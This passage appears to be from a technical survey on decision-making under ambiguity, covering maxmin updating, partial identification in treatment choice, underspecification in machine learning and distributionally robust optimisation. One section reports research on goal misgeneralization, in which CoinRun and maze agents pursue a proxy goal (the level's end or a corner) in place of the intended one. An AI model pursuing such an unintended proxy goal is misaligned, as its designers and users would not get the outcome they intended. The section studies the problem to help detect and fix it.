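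The prospect of learning also affects what an ambiguity-averse investor does today. Suppose five years of data show a premium of −15 per cent a year. She holds no stocks if she looks only at the next trading period, but close to 30 per cent if she is investing for ten years. The stocks are a hedge. High returns would push her estimate of the premium towards zero, where she could not bet confidently in either direction, but the gains on her stocks would compensate her.

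### A prior over the changes

A Bayesian would say that the ambiguity lasts only because the learner declines to form beliefs about how conditions change. Regime-switching models in economics treat changing conditions as hidden states and assign probabilities to transitions between them. Someone who used such a model for the urn would start with a prior over the administrators' habits and update it with every draw.

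Epstein and Schneider answer that a regime-switching model assumes knowledge their learner lacks. People in such a model never stop learning about the current state, but they know from the start how likely the states are to change. Their learner has been told nothing about how the administrators choose. She has the same information about every urn, and the standard Bayesian model for that situation treats the draws as coming from one fixed distribution that she will eventually learn. Epstein and Schneider consider this too ambitious for a complicated environment.

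The disagreement is about whether earlier administrators are a guide to the next one. Suppose the coin ball is black and each administrator tosses a coin to decide between one and three other black balls. Each draw then has a 0.4 or 0.8 chance of being black, but the draws look exactly like those from a fixed urn with three black balls in five. After thousands of draws, a Bayesian who regards the administrators as a random sample from one population forecasts 0.6, which is right if the next administrator comes from that population too. Epstein and Schneider's learner keeps the whole range from 0.4 to 0.8. This protects the learner if the next administrator has different habits, but otherwise makes her turn down good bets. Epstein and Schneider point out that no finite sample can distinguish a large class of changing processes from a fixed one, so the draws alone will not settle the disagreement.

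In Epstein and Schneider's model, the modeller decides in advance what belongs in θ and what belongs in L, and nothing in the model explains that choice. They also acknowledge that they have no counterpart to de Finetti's theorem, which derives the Bayesian model of repeated draws from a simple condition on beliefs.

### Discarding theories after the fact

Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating*, objects to the test that discards theories. He imagines two urns, each with one black ball, one white ball and a third that could be either. A coin toss decided the color of the third ball in the risky urn, but the learner doesn't know how the third ball in the ambiguous urn was chosen. Her set of priors for the ambiguous urn contains every probability from 0 to 1 that the third ball is black. A maxmin chooser initially values a $1 bet on black at $0.50 for the risky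 urn and $0.33 for the ambiguous one.

She then sees one black ball drawn from each urn. The chance of black from the risky urn rises to 5/9, or about 0.556. For the ambiguous urn, the highest probability any prior gave this draw was 2/3, under the prior that the third ball is surely black. With α = 4/5, she discards every prior that gave the draw less than 4/5 of that, or 8/15. The remaining priors put the probability of a black third ball at 0.6 or more. Bayes' rule raises 0.6 to 0.75, so her lowest chance of drawing black is now 7/12, or about 0.583. She therefore switches to preferring the ambiguous urn, although she saw the same color from both.

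The wider set causes the problem. Someone whose priors ran only from 1/4 to 3/4 would at first have valued the bet on the ambiguous urn more highly, at $0.42. After the black draw she would value it at $0.52, less than the person who began with more ambiguity. Priors are judged against the best-fitting one, and the full set includes an extreme prior that fits a black draw so well that moderate priors fall short.

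Any α below 3/4 would prevent the switch in this example, but Heyen proves that for every α above zero, some urn and some sequence of draws produce a similar switch. At the α of 0.15 that Epstein and Schneider use for stocks, a switch away from an urn with a uniform prior would need at least seven possible compositions.

Prior-by-prior updating (α = 0) never produces these reversals, and Heyen calls it the obvious alternative. For the changing urn, however, it can increase ambiguity. If 3/5 of the draws are black, the coin ball may be black and half of the other balls black on average, or the coin ball may be white and every administrator may have put in three black balls. Prior-by-prior updating never rules out either explanation, so the chance of black on the next draw ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 before any draws.

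For any α above zero, the learner eventually drops the explanation that the coin ball is white. If that explanation is true, she becomes wrongly certain that the coin ball is black and puts the chance of black at 0.4 or more, even though one unusual administrator could make it 0.2. Theorem 1 identifies the θ on which her beliefs settle, but it does not guarantee that this θ is true.

### Signals of varying precision

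Prior-by-prior updating can also leave ambiguity that another method would remove. Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, study someone who estimates a number without knowing how precise her information is. In their model, each signal comes from a normal distribution centred on the true number, with a standard deviation that lies in a known range but can vary from one signal to the next. Under prior-by-prior updating, she applies Bayes' rule for every possible assignment of standard deviations to signals.

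With unlimited data, each assignment leads to certainty about a number, but the number differs across assignments. Reshidi and colleagues show that these numbers fill an interval and that the estimate a decision maker chooses for the worst case is generically wrong. Even a little ambiguity about precision may lead to a large error.

For example, suppose the true number is 0 and every signal has a standard deviation of 1, but she knows only that each standard deviation is between 1 and 2. Bayes' rule weights signals by the inverse of their variance, so a signal with a standard deviation of 2 counts a quarter as much as one with a standard deviation of 1. One of the possible assignments gives 1 to every signal above 0.55 and 2 to every signal below it. Under that assignment, her estimate converges to about 0.55, and the mirror image of the assignment takes it to −0.55. (If the precision were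 unknown but constant, all the signals would count equally and every assignment would lead to 0.)

Cheng (2026), in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, observes that the plain average of the signals converges to the true number whatever the standard deviations are. The ambiguity in this model therefore comes from the updating rule, not a lack of information in the data. The changing urn is a harder case because no way of processing the draws would reveal what the next administrator will do.

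### Do the data still improve the decision?

A learner who cannot remove her ambiguity might still use data to choose better. Cheng compares a maxmin chooser who uses the data to shrink her set of possible processes with one who ignores the data and keeps the original set. He calls the second chooser's decision the benchmark, and judges both decisions by their expected payoff under the true process, which he assumes is in the original set.

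In his example, Netflix considers how to recommend a film. Either every viewer has a 1/3 chance of liking it, or each viewer has a chance of either 3/5 or 1, and nobody knows which chance any given viewer has. The table gives the payoffs for two separate decisions: how strongly to promote the film and whether to keep it.

| Option | If liked | If disliked | Expected at 1/3 | Expected at 3/5 | Expected at 1 |
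|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote strongly | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Promote mildly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Keep | 1 | −1 | −0.33 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Remove | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0 |

For the promotion decision, the worst case for both options is a chance of 1/3, so the benchmark is to promote mildly. Suppose the true chance is 1/3, and Netflix shrinks its set by maximum likelihood, keeping only the processes that make the data most probable. About one viewer in three will like the film. The true process gives one like and two dislikes a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.148. But some process in the set assigns a chance of 1 to each viewer who liked the film and 3/5 to each viewer who did not, which gives the same three reactions a higher probability of 1 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.16. Netflix therefore discards the true process. It now believes that every viewer has at least a 3/5 chance of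 liking the film, so it promotes the film strongly and earns 0 on average instead of 1/6.

A more lenient test only delays the mistake. The false process's probability relative to the truth grows by a factor of 1.08 with every three viewers, so after 300 viewers it is about 2,200 times as probable as the truth. With Epstein and Schneider's rule and α = 0.1, Netflix would discard the truth after about 90 viewers. Cheng compares the problem to overfitting. A process that can assign a different chance to each viewer is flexible enough to fit the sample better than the truth does.

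His remedy, the empirical distribution method, uses only averages. For each process, Netflix averages the viewers' chances of liking the film and keeps the process if this average is within some small ε of the observed share of likes. By the law of large numbers, Netflix almost surely keeps the true process once the sample is large enough. If the truth is 1/3, the observed share approaches 1/3, and Netflix rules out all the other processes because their averages are at least 3/5. It then promotes the film mildly and earns 1/6. If another process is true, Netflix promotes the film strongly, which beats the benchmark.

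For finite samples, Cheng proposes computing an ordinary confidence interval as though all viewers were identical, then keeping every process whose average chance of a like falls inside it. In large samples, the resulting set contains the true process with at least the stated confidence. Differences between viewers do not weaken this guarantee because, for a given average chance, they never make the number of likes more variable.

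The method doesn't remove the ambiguity. In another of Cheng's models, each coin's chance of heads is (1 − δ)θ + δψ, where θ is the same for all the coins and ψ can differ from coin to coin, taking any value from 0 to 1. With unlimited data, the forecast for the next coin is still a range, the observed share of heads plus or minus δ. For δ = 0.2 and a share of 60 per cent, the 95 per cent method gives a range of about 0.30 to 0.89 after 100 flips and 0.39 to 0.81 after 10,000. More flips can't make the range narrower than 0.40 to 0.80.

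A method that is more cautious about the truth can also leave more ambiguity than Epstein and Schneider's rule. If the share of black draws from the changing urn settles between 0.4 and 0.6, the empirical distribution method never rules out either colour for the coin ball. Epstein and Schneider's rule selects one colour unless the share is exactly one half, but it may select the wrong one.

### Options with different worst cases

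Data can reliably help only if the revised set still contains the truth. Cheng's first theorem shows that if the truth is neither in the revised set nor a mixture of the processes in it, using the data makes the decision worse in at least one choice between an uncertain option and a sure payoff.

Whether keeping the truth is also enough depends on the options. Cheng calls a decision problem monotone if every option f has payoffs of the form

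f = λ_f · g + c_f, with λ_f ≥ 0,

for a single function g of future outcomes. All the options then do better when the expected value of g is higher, and they share a worst case. Both promotion options fit this form, with g equal to 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike. So does the problem of a firm that chooses what share of output to pay a worker of unknown productivity, under Cheng's assumptions about pay and effort.

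In monotone problems, a smaller set that still contains the truth never leads to a worse decision than the benchmark, and in some it leads to a better one. Shrinking the set can only raise the lowest expected value of g. If this makes the chooser switch, it must be to an option with a larger λ_f, which gains more as the expected value of g rises. The true expected value is at least as high as the new minimum, so the switch improves the decision.

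The choice between keeping and removing the film is not monotone, because viewers' likes raise the payoff from keeping it and lower the payoff from removing it. Without data, the worst case is −0.33 for keeping it and 0 for removing it, so the benchmark is to remove it. Suppose that every viewer, past and future, has a 3/5 chance of liking the film. Netflix sees 60 per cent likes and correctly rules out a chance of 1/3. The worst case for keeping the film rises to 0.2, while the worst case for removing it is still 0, because future viewers might all be certain to like it. Netflix therefore keeps the film and earns 0.2 on average, when ignoring the data and removing it would have earned 0.4. The data make its decision worse even though the true process is still in its set.

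Cheng proves that using the data can lead to the worse choice between any two non-monotone options, provided that each is better than the other under some process and that their payoffs depend on finitely many future outcomes. For every such pair, this happens with some original set of processes, some true process and some smaller set that still contains the true process.

He also shows that no stricter rule can rescue every decision. Let C be the original set of forecasts of the future, including mixtures, and let P* be the true forecast. Data improve the robust decision across all problems only if the revised set, again including mixtures, equals

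w · P* + (1 − w) · C

for some weight w above 0 and up to 1. Constructing this set requires knowing P*, and any given revised set can have this form for only one true forecast. Suppose all past viewers had a 3/5 chance of liking the film. Future viewers might have the same chance or might all be certain to like it, and the sample would look the same either way. Removing the film is better in one case and keeping it is better in the other, so no rule based on the sample can choose correctly in both.

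A weaker guarantee does hold for every decision. If the smaller set still contains the true process, the decision based on that set earns, under that process, at least the benchmark's worst-case payoff. Netflix's mistaken choice to keep the film earns 0.2, which is more than the 0 guaranteed by removing it without looking at the data.

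## Which questions can data from training never settle?

The changing urn stays ambiguous because a new administrator refills it before every draw. A question can also stay open when nothing changes, because the kind of data we have can't answer it.

Marinacci and Massari give the example of an urn with balls of three colours, a, b and c. The learner considers two models, and the probability of a is 1/2 in both. One model gives b a probability of 3/8 and c 1/8, while the other gives b 1/8 and c 3/8. She has two priors, one putting a probability of 0.3 on the first model and the other 0.7. Every ball she then draws is colour a.

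Each of these draws is equally likely under both models, so Bayes' rule leaves both priors unchanged. Her two forecasts of b on the next draw stay at 0.3 × 3/8 + 0.7 × 1/8 = 0.2 and 0.7 × 3/8 + 0.3 × 1/8 = 0.3, however many draws she has seen. As a maxmin chooser, she places a value of $20 on a ticket that pays $100 if b is drawn, and the same value on a ticket for c. She values the two tickets together at $50, because the probability of drawing b or c is 1/2 under both models.

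Both models are wrong here, and she could notice, since ten a's in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 under either. But her two forecasts of b can also stay unchanged when one of the models is true. Suppose an assistant draws the balls and tells her only whether each one is a. About half are, as both models predict, and her forecasts of b stay at 0.2 and 0.3.

A question is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would single out one answer. Manski argues that when a question is not identified, ambiguity remains however large the sample. Doob's theorem assumes that the question is identified, so it does not apply to these cases.

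### Missing outcomes

Suppose a clinic gives a new treatment to many patients but learns the outcome for only 80 per cent of them. Of these, 70 per cent recovered. If q is the recovery rate among the patients it lost track of, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × q.

The data don't constrain q, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate could be anything from 0.56 to 0.76. The lecture slides *Partial Identification* derive the same kind of bounds for the chance that a house would sell, when some houses never go on the market. The width of the interval always equals the share of missing cases. Sampling error makes each end of the clinic's interval uncertain by about 0.023 with 1,000 known outcomes and about 0.002 with 100,000, but the interval stays 0.2 wide.

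Whether the missing outcomes matter depends on the standard treatment's cure rate. If it cures 50 per cent of patients, the new treatment is better whatever happened to the missing patients. If it cures 62 per cent, the better choice depends on how many of the missing patients were cured.

| Share given the new treatment | Recovery rate if q = 0 | Recovery rate if q = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
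| None | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.140 |
| 70 per cent | 0.578 | 0.718 | 0.042 |
| All | 0.560 | 0.760 | 0.060 |

A maxmin chooser keeps the standard treatment, and would switch only if more than 77.5 per cent of the patients with known outcomes had recovered. A minimax-regret chooser splits the patients between the two treatments. By Manski's formula, the new treatment's share is its greatest possible advantage divided by the sum of both treatments' greatest possible advantages. Here that is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.06), or 70 per cent. If everyone must get the same treatment, minimax regret selects the new one.

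Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, worked out how much additional observations help in a similar problem. A planner tests two treatments on a random sample from a share p of the population, and the rest may respond differently to both. No amount of data brings the worst-case regret below (1 − p)/2, which is 0.1 when p is 0.8. Even if the treatments work equally well in the part the planner can sample, either could still be better overall by as much as 0.2, and splitting the population evenly between them limits the loss to half of that.

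Stoye was surprised that the planner reaches this limit with a finite sample. For p = 0.8 and outcomes that are either success or failure, his formulas give a worst-case regret of 0.5 with no data, about 0.16 after one observation and 0.1 from the 25th onwards. Later observations can still help in less extreme cases, such as when one treatment is somewhat better among the people the planner can sample.

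Statisticians often discard any decision rule that another rule sometimes beats and never loses to. The rules that remain are called admissible. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* shows that in its setting every decision rule is admissible when the data leave a range of possible effects. Someone choosing a treatment therefore needs a further principle, such as maxmin, minimax regret or a prior.

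### What a single prior hides

A Bayesian with one prior gets a single estimate. If she thinks every value of q is equally likely, then with unlimited data she estimates the overall recovery rate at 0.66 and gives everyone the new treatment. A colleague suspects that patients who got worse were more likely to disappear, and expects q to be about 0.2. He estimates the rate at 0.60 and gives everyone the standard treatment. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and another million patients with the same share of missing outcomes would not bring their estimates closer.

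Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, explain this by splitting the prior into two parts. Let φ stand for everything that the data can reveal, such as the recovery rate among patients with known outcomes, and let θ stand for the full description, which includes q. Then

P(θ in A | data) = ∫ P(θ in A | φ) dP(φ | data)

for any set A of possible descriptions. The data change beliefs about φ. They never change beliefs about θ given φ, because all the values of θ that share the same φ make the data equally likely.

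The resulting estimate can look much more precise than the data justify. Suppose a third Bayesian's prior for q is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 20, which is equivalent to having seen 20 recoveries and 20 failures. Her 95 per cent interval for the overall rate is about 0.63 to 0.69, although the data allow anything from 0.56 to 0.76. Giacomini and Kitagawa propose measuring the share of the precision that comes from the part of the prior that data cannot revise. Here that share is about 70 per cent.

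Giacomini and Kitagawa instead keep a single prior for φ but allow every possible belief about the rest. The analyst then reports the lowest and highest posterior probability of a claim. For the claim that the new treatment beats the standard one, the lowest approaches 0 and the highest approaches 1 as the data grow. The set of posterior means for the recovery rate converges to the interval from 0.56 to 0.76. When they applied the method to a standard model of monetary policy, every 90 per cent range they reported included zero effect. Assumptions about the signs of effects were weak on their own, so the results of an ordinary Bayesian analysis depended largely on the prior.

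Giacomini and Kitagawa do not claim that everyone should use many priors. If earlier studies had traced lost patients and found that few recovered, the pessimistic colleague would have good grounds for his estimate. But if an analyst chose the prior for convenience, the data will never correct it.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) applies a similar division to economic models with discrete outcomes. It places a prior on the probabilities that the data can reveal, then converts the resulting posterior into a posterior for the set of answers consistent with those probabilities. The paper proves that this posterior converges on the right set, but data of the same kind cannot show which member of the set is true.

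### Models with equal test scores

Developers of machine-learning systems usually test a trained model on examples held back from the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on such a test. These models may still behave differently on other inputs.

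D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which the forecaster's model is exactly right but has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that someone stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. Both β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 give growth of 0.1 a day, but about 6 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30 per cent in the second. The researchers found that their forecast depended on the value of D at which they started the fitting.

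They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

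These 50 copies all learned from the same images, so their spread doesn't show what would happen with more images of the same kind. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger classifier first trained on a much bigger collection of images. It was far more accurate on every test, but the spread between copies did not shrink consistently. Among copies that differed only in their final stage of training, the standard deviation on pixelated images was 0.8 points, lower than for ResNet-50. On images with altered contrast, it was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

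A genetic example is closer to a true identification problem. Some gene variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts eye pressure from one of them does about as well as a model that uses another, even if only one affects the eye. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such models with different choices of variants, using data from a mostly British population. The models performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

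### The coin at the end of the level

Rewards can leave the same kind of gap as labels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

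The levels varied in other ways, because a program generated them with different layouts and obstacles. From this variety the agent learned to handle new levels, but not which goal to pursue. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. In a set of 100,000 levels, that would be 2,000 where the two goals could require different actions, and adding more levels like the other 98,000 would not help distinguish the goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

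An agent may still learn the wrong goal from data that distinguish it from the right one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers then retrained it with the cheese placed at random in a larger region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Identification guarantees that enough data could separate two answers, but a learning algorithm may still produce the wrong one if that answer is easier to learn and earns nearly as much reward.

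When the training data fit more than one answer, the algorithm's tendencies determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in training determined whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers had wanted the agent to seek lines.

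These networks are small by current standards, and a more broadly trained system's data may include coins in many more places. That would help because the two goals would then earn different rewards in some cases. A larger network trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end would still receive the same rewards for either goal.

### Settling the question

A small amount of the right data can settle a question that any amount of the wrong data would leave open. Suppose the clinic picks 100 of its lost patients at random, traces them all and finds that 40 recovered. The estimate of the overall recovery rate becomes 0.64, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.621 to 0.659 if the clinic already has many known outcomes. The new treatment now looks better than the standard one at 0.62. But if the clinic could find only 90 of the 100, and 36 of those had recovered, the range would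 again extend below 0.62, because the other ten might all have failed to recover. For the epidemic, D'Amour and colleagues point out that forecasters use separate evidence on how long patients stay infectious and how often people come into contact.

Assumptions can also narrow the range. If the lost patients recovered at the same rate as the others, the overall rate is 0.70. If they did no better than the others, it is between 0.56 and 0.70. The clinic can't test either assumption with its existing records. Stronger assumptions give more definite conclusions but make them less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

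Some assumptions are fairly safe, and Manski gives the example of drug doses. Trials usually test only a few doses, and their results alone give no information about the others. Doctors often find it credible that a higher dose never works less well against the disease and never causes fewer side effects. If 30 per cent of patients stay ill on one tablet and 10 per cent on three, then between 10 and 30 per cent would stay ill on two, and the side-effect rate on two tablets would likewise fall between the rates on one and three. A doctor might reasonably prescribe two tablets even though no trial has tested that dose. But the assumption can fail if the disease and the side effects interact.

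The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) also had to depend on assumptions. It trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued to learn on levels where the coin could be elsewhere, but without reward information. The paper reports that the agent learned to pursue the coin. From the new levels, it could learn that getting the coin and reaching the end of the level conflict, but not which goal the designers intended. If the designers had wanted it to reach the end, it would have received exactly the same data, so its preference for the coin must have come from the design of the algorithm.

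Another approach is to keep several answers and ask for help only where they conflict. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn train several predictors that all fit the labelled examples but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled examples from the situation where the system will operate. They then use a few labels from that situation to choose between the predictors. In CoinRun, one predictor might favour the coin and another the end of the level. A single label for a level with the coin in the middle would decide between them, while labels for levels where both agree would not help. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports substantially better performance than earlier approaches on data that leave the answer open in this way.

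The method requires developers to have examples from the new situation in advance, and someone who knows the right labels. It also works only if one of the predictors is right. If they all make the same mistake, they will not disagree about it, so the method cannot find the examples that would expose it.

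## How are ambiguity sets built from data, and how fast do they shrink?

Suppose conditions never change and the data record everything relevant to the decision. Each observation is then an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and a large enough sample will closely resemble it. But every real sample is finite, so someone who wants a robust decision has to judge how far the true distribution might be from the sample.

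Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) turns that judgement into a decision. Write x for the decision, ξ for the uncertain outcome and ℓ(x, ξ) for the loss. The DRO problem is

min over x of max over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[ℓ(x, ξ)],

where 𝒫 is the ambiguity set. This is the maxmin rule with losses in place of utilities. If 𝒫 contains only the empirical distribution, which gives every observation the same probability, the solution is the ordinary decision that would have lost least on the sample.

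### Three kinds of ambiguity set

A baker has recorded the demand for cakes on five days: 6, 8, 9, 11 and 16. Each unsold cake costs her 1, and each cake she could have sold but did not make costs her 3. On the recorded days, making 11 cakes would have cost her 5 a day on average, less than making any other number.

The oldest ambiguity sets fix only a few averages, called moments. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a stocking problem like the baker's with only the mean and variance of demand known. The baker's records have a mean of 10 and a variance of 11.6. Many very different distributions share those two numbers, including one in which customers want about 8 cakes on three days out of four and about 16 on the fourth. Several years of records could make that distribution very implausible, but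 it would stay in the set as long as the mean and variance did not change. A moment set therefore does not shrink to a single distribution, even with unlimited data.

A divergence ball contains every distribution whose divergence from a central one is at most some radius. The centre is usually the empirical distribution P̂. Two common choices are

KL divergence: Σ q_i log(q_i / p̂_i)

chi-squared divergence: Σ (q_i − p̂_i)² / p̂_i.

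Both are infinite if Q gives any probability to a value that has zero probability under P̂. So the distributions in the ball can only reweight the five recorded values, and a demand of 17 stays impossible however large the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball around the sample contains it with probability zero. Swapping Q and P̂ in the KL formula would allow new values, but every distribution in the ball would still have to give positive probability to each recorded value, which no continuous distribution does.

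Divergence balls work better when the outcome can take only a few values. If demand could take only the five recorded values, the standard large-sample theory of the chi-squared test would give a radius of about 9.5/N for 95 per cent confidence after N days. A radius of 0.1 would then correspond to about 95 days of records.

A Wasserstein ball allows new values by measuring how far probability has to move. The distance between two distributions is the smallest total movement that turns one into the other, where each amount of probability is multiplied by how far it moves. If the baker moves a fifth of the probability from 16 cakes to 18.5, the total is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Moving a thousandth of the probability from 16 to 516 gives the same total, so a ball of radius 0.5 around the original distribution contains both of the resulting distributions.

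The choice of set can change the decision. The radii in this table are only illustrative.

| Ambiguity set | Best number of cakes | Highest average cost in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution only | 11 | 5.0 |
| Mean 10 and variance 11.6 | 12 | 5.9 |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 0.1 | 14 | 6.1 |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.5 | 11 | 6.5 |

### The worst case in a Wasserstein ball

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that for many losses, finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball reduces to a finite convex program, even though the ball contains infinitely many distributions. Computers can solve such programs efficiently, and in the simplest case the answer is a formula that one can check by hand.

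It uses the loss's Lipschitz constant L, which is the steepest rate at which the loss changes as the outcome changes. Moving an amount of probability δ over a distance d uses up δd of the radius and raises the expected loss by at most Lδd. The whole radius ε can therefore raise it by at most εL. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, report that this bound is exact if the loss is convex and the outcome can take any value:

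worst-case expected loss = average loss on the sample + ε × L.

For the baker, L is 3, the cost of each missing cake. If she makes 11, her costs on the five days are 5, 3, 2, 0 and 15, which average 5. With a radius of 0.5, the formula gives a worst case of 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. Changing the demand of 16 to 18.5 produces this worst case, because the cost on that day rises from 15 to 22.5 and the average rises by 1.5. The one-in-a-thousand chance of 516 customers would add the same amount, 0.001 × 500 × 3 = 1.5.

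The steepest slope is 3 however many cakes she makes, so the radius adds the same amount to every option. Her robust decision is therefore to make 11 cakes at every radius, the same as her ordinary decision. Robustness in this sense doesn't change her decision after only five days, although her ambiguity is still large.

### The link to regularisation

The radius does affect the decision when the losses of some options change faster with the data than those of others. Suppose the baker predicts demand with a weighted sum of readings from two thermometers that nearly always agree. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give an average error of 1.0 cakes on her records. Weights of 3 and −2 give an average error of 0.9, but they raise the forecast by three cakes if the first thermometer reads one degree too high.

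If only the readings are uncertain, the Lipschitz constant of the absolute error is the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖. The robust problem is then to minimise

average error on the sample + ε‖w‖.

The equal and unequal weight vectors have lengths of about 0.71 and 3.61. With a radius of 0.05, the equal weights are the robust choice because they score 1.035, lower than the 1.080 for the unequal weights. Below a radius of about 0.035, the unequal weights score lower.

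Regularisation, a standard way to stop a machine-learning model from fitting noise, adds a penalty for large weights. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for several common methods of classification and prediction, it is equivalent to a DRO problem in which the radius of the ambiguity set is the size of the penalty. The equivalence assumes no uncertainty about the quantity being predicted, such as the recorded demand. Under that assumption, a developer who reduces the penalty as data accumulate is also shrinking an ambiguity set.

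### A radius with a guarantee

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn worked out how large the ball must be to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. They assume N independent draws from one fixed distribution with light tails, which means that E[exp(‖ξ‖^a)] is finite for some a > 1. Any bounded outcome satisfies this condition. A result by the probabilists Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin then gives, once N is large enough, the radius

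ε_N(β) = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m, 2)).

Here m is the number of quantities that make up each outcome, so m is 1 for a baker who sells one kind of cake and 10 for one who sells ten kinds. The case m = 2 needs a slightly more complicated formula. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on the tails of the distribution. Greater confidence requires only a slightly larger ambiguity set, because β enters only through a logarithm.

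Their Theorem 3.5 uses this radius to bound the loss of the robust decision. With probability at least 1 − β, the ball contains the true distribution, and the decision's true expected loss is then at most the highest expected loss in the ball. If 0.5 were such a radius for β = 0.05, the baker could be 95 per cent confident that making 11 cakes costs at most 6.5 a day on average. The sample average of 5 comes with no such guarantee. It is likely to be too low, because she chose 11 for doing best on those five days. This bias is known as the optimizer's curse.

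Theorem 3.6 assumes that the confidence level rises with the sample size N, fast enough that the values of β have a finite sum but slowly enough that the radius still tends to zero. Then, with probability one, the ball contains the true distribution for every sufficiently large N. Any two distributions in the ball are at most two radii apart, so they all converge to the true distribution as the radius shrinks. The worst-case loss converges to the lowest expected loss achievable under the true distribution, and any limit of the robust decisions is optimal.

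The theorem requires conditions on the loss as well as on the data. Suppose the loss is ξ² and the outcome ξ is always 0, so every sample matches the truth exactly. A ball of radius ε contains distributions that give probability ε/ρ to an outcome of ρ, for any ρ above ε. The expected loss under such a distribution is ερ, which grows without limit as ρ increases. The worst-case loss is therefore infinite for every positive radius, even though the ball shrinks to a single distribution as ε goes to 0. Theorem 3.6 excludes such cases by requiring that the loss grow at most linearly. For squared losses, one can use a ball based on squared distances, which keeps the worst case finite.

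The assumption of a fixed distribution matters more. The formula shrinks the radius as N grows, even if the draws come from different distributions. For the changing urn, the ball would shrink around the past share of black draws, even though the next administrator might change the mix. The formula cannot give a radius that also covers such changes.

### The effect of dimension

With one kind of cake, the guaranteed radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data. With m quantities, where m is three or more, the radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m), so halving it takes 2^m times as much data.

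| Quantities in each outcome | Data needed to halve the guaranteed radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 5 | 32 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | about 1 million times |

With β fixed, a baker with ten kinds of cake and 100 days of records would need 102,400 days of records, or about 280 years, to halve her radius. For Theorem 3.6, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest β = exp(−√N), which raises the required confidence so fast that halving the radius for ten quantities takes about a million times as much data. Setting β = 1/N² would also satisfy the theorem and add only a logarithmic factor to the fixed-β rate.

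A continuous distribution is hard to approximate with a finite number of points because each point has to represent the region around it. Halving the spacing of a grid requires twice as many points in each direction, or 2^10 times as many in ten dimensions. Kuhn and colleagues note that even someone who knew the true distribution and could place the N points freely would not achieve a better rate.

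Assumptions about the shape of the distribution can avoid this. If the baker knows that demand for her ten cakes follows a normal distribution, she only has to estimate the means, variances and correlations, and her errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N. She could also drop the normal assumption and protect herself against every distribution whose mean and covariances are close to her estimates. Kuhn and colleagues show that the margin around the estimates shrinks at about the same rate. But this is a moment set, which restricts only the mean and covariances, so it still contains many distributions when the margin has shrunk to zero.

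### Why smaller radii usually suffice

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their formula in practice because it gives overly cautious decisions. The known values of c₁ and c₂ make the ball larger than necessary, so the true distribution falls outside it much less often than β allows. The formula also doesn't use the observed values, which may show that the problem is easier than the general theory assumes.

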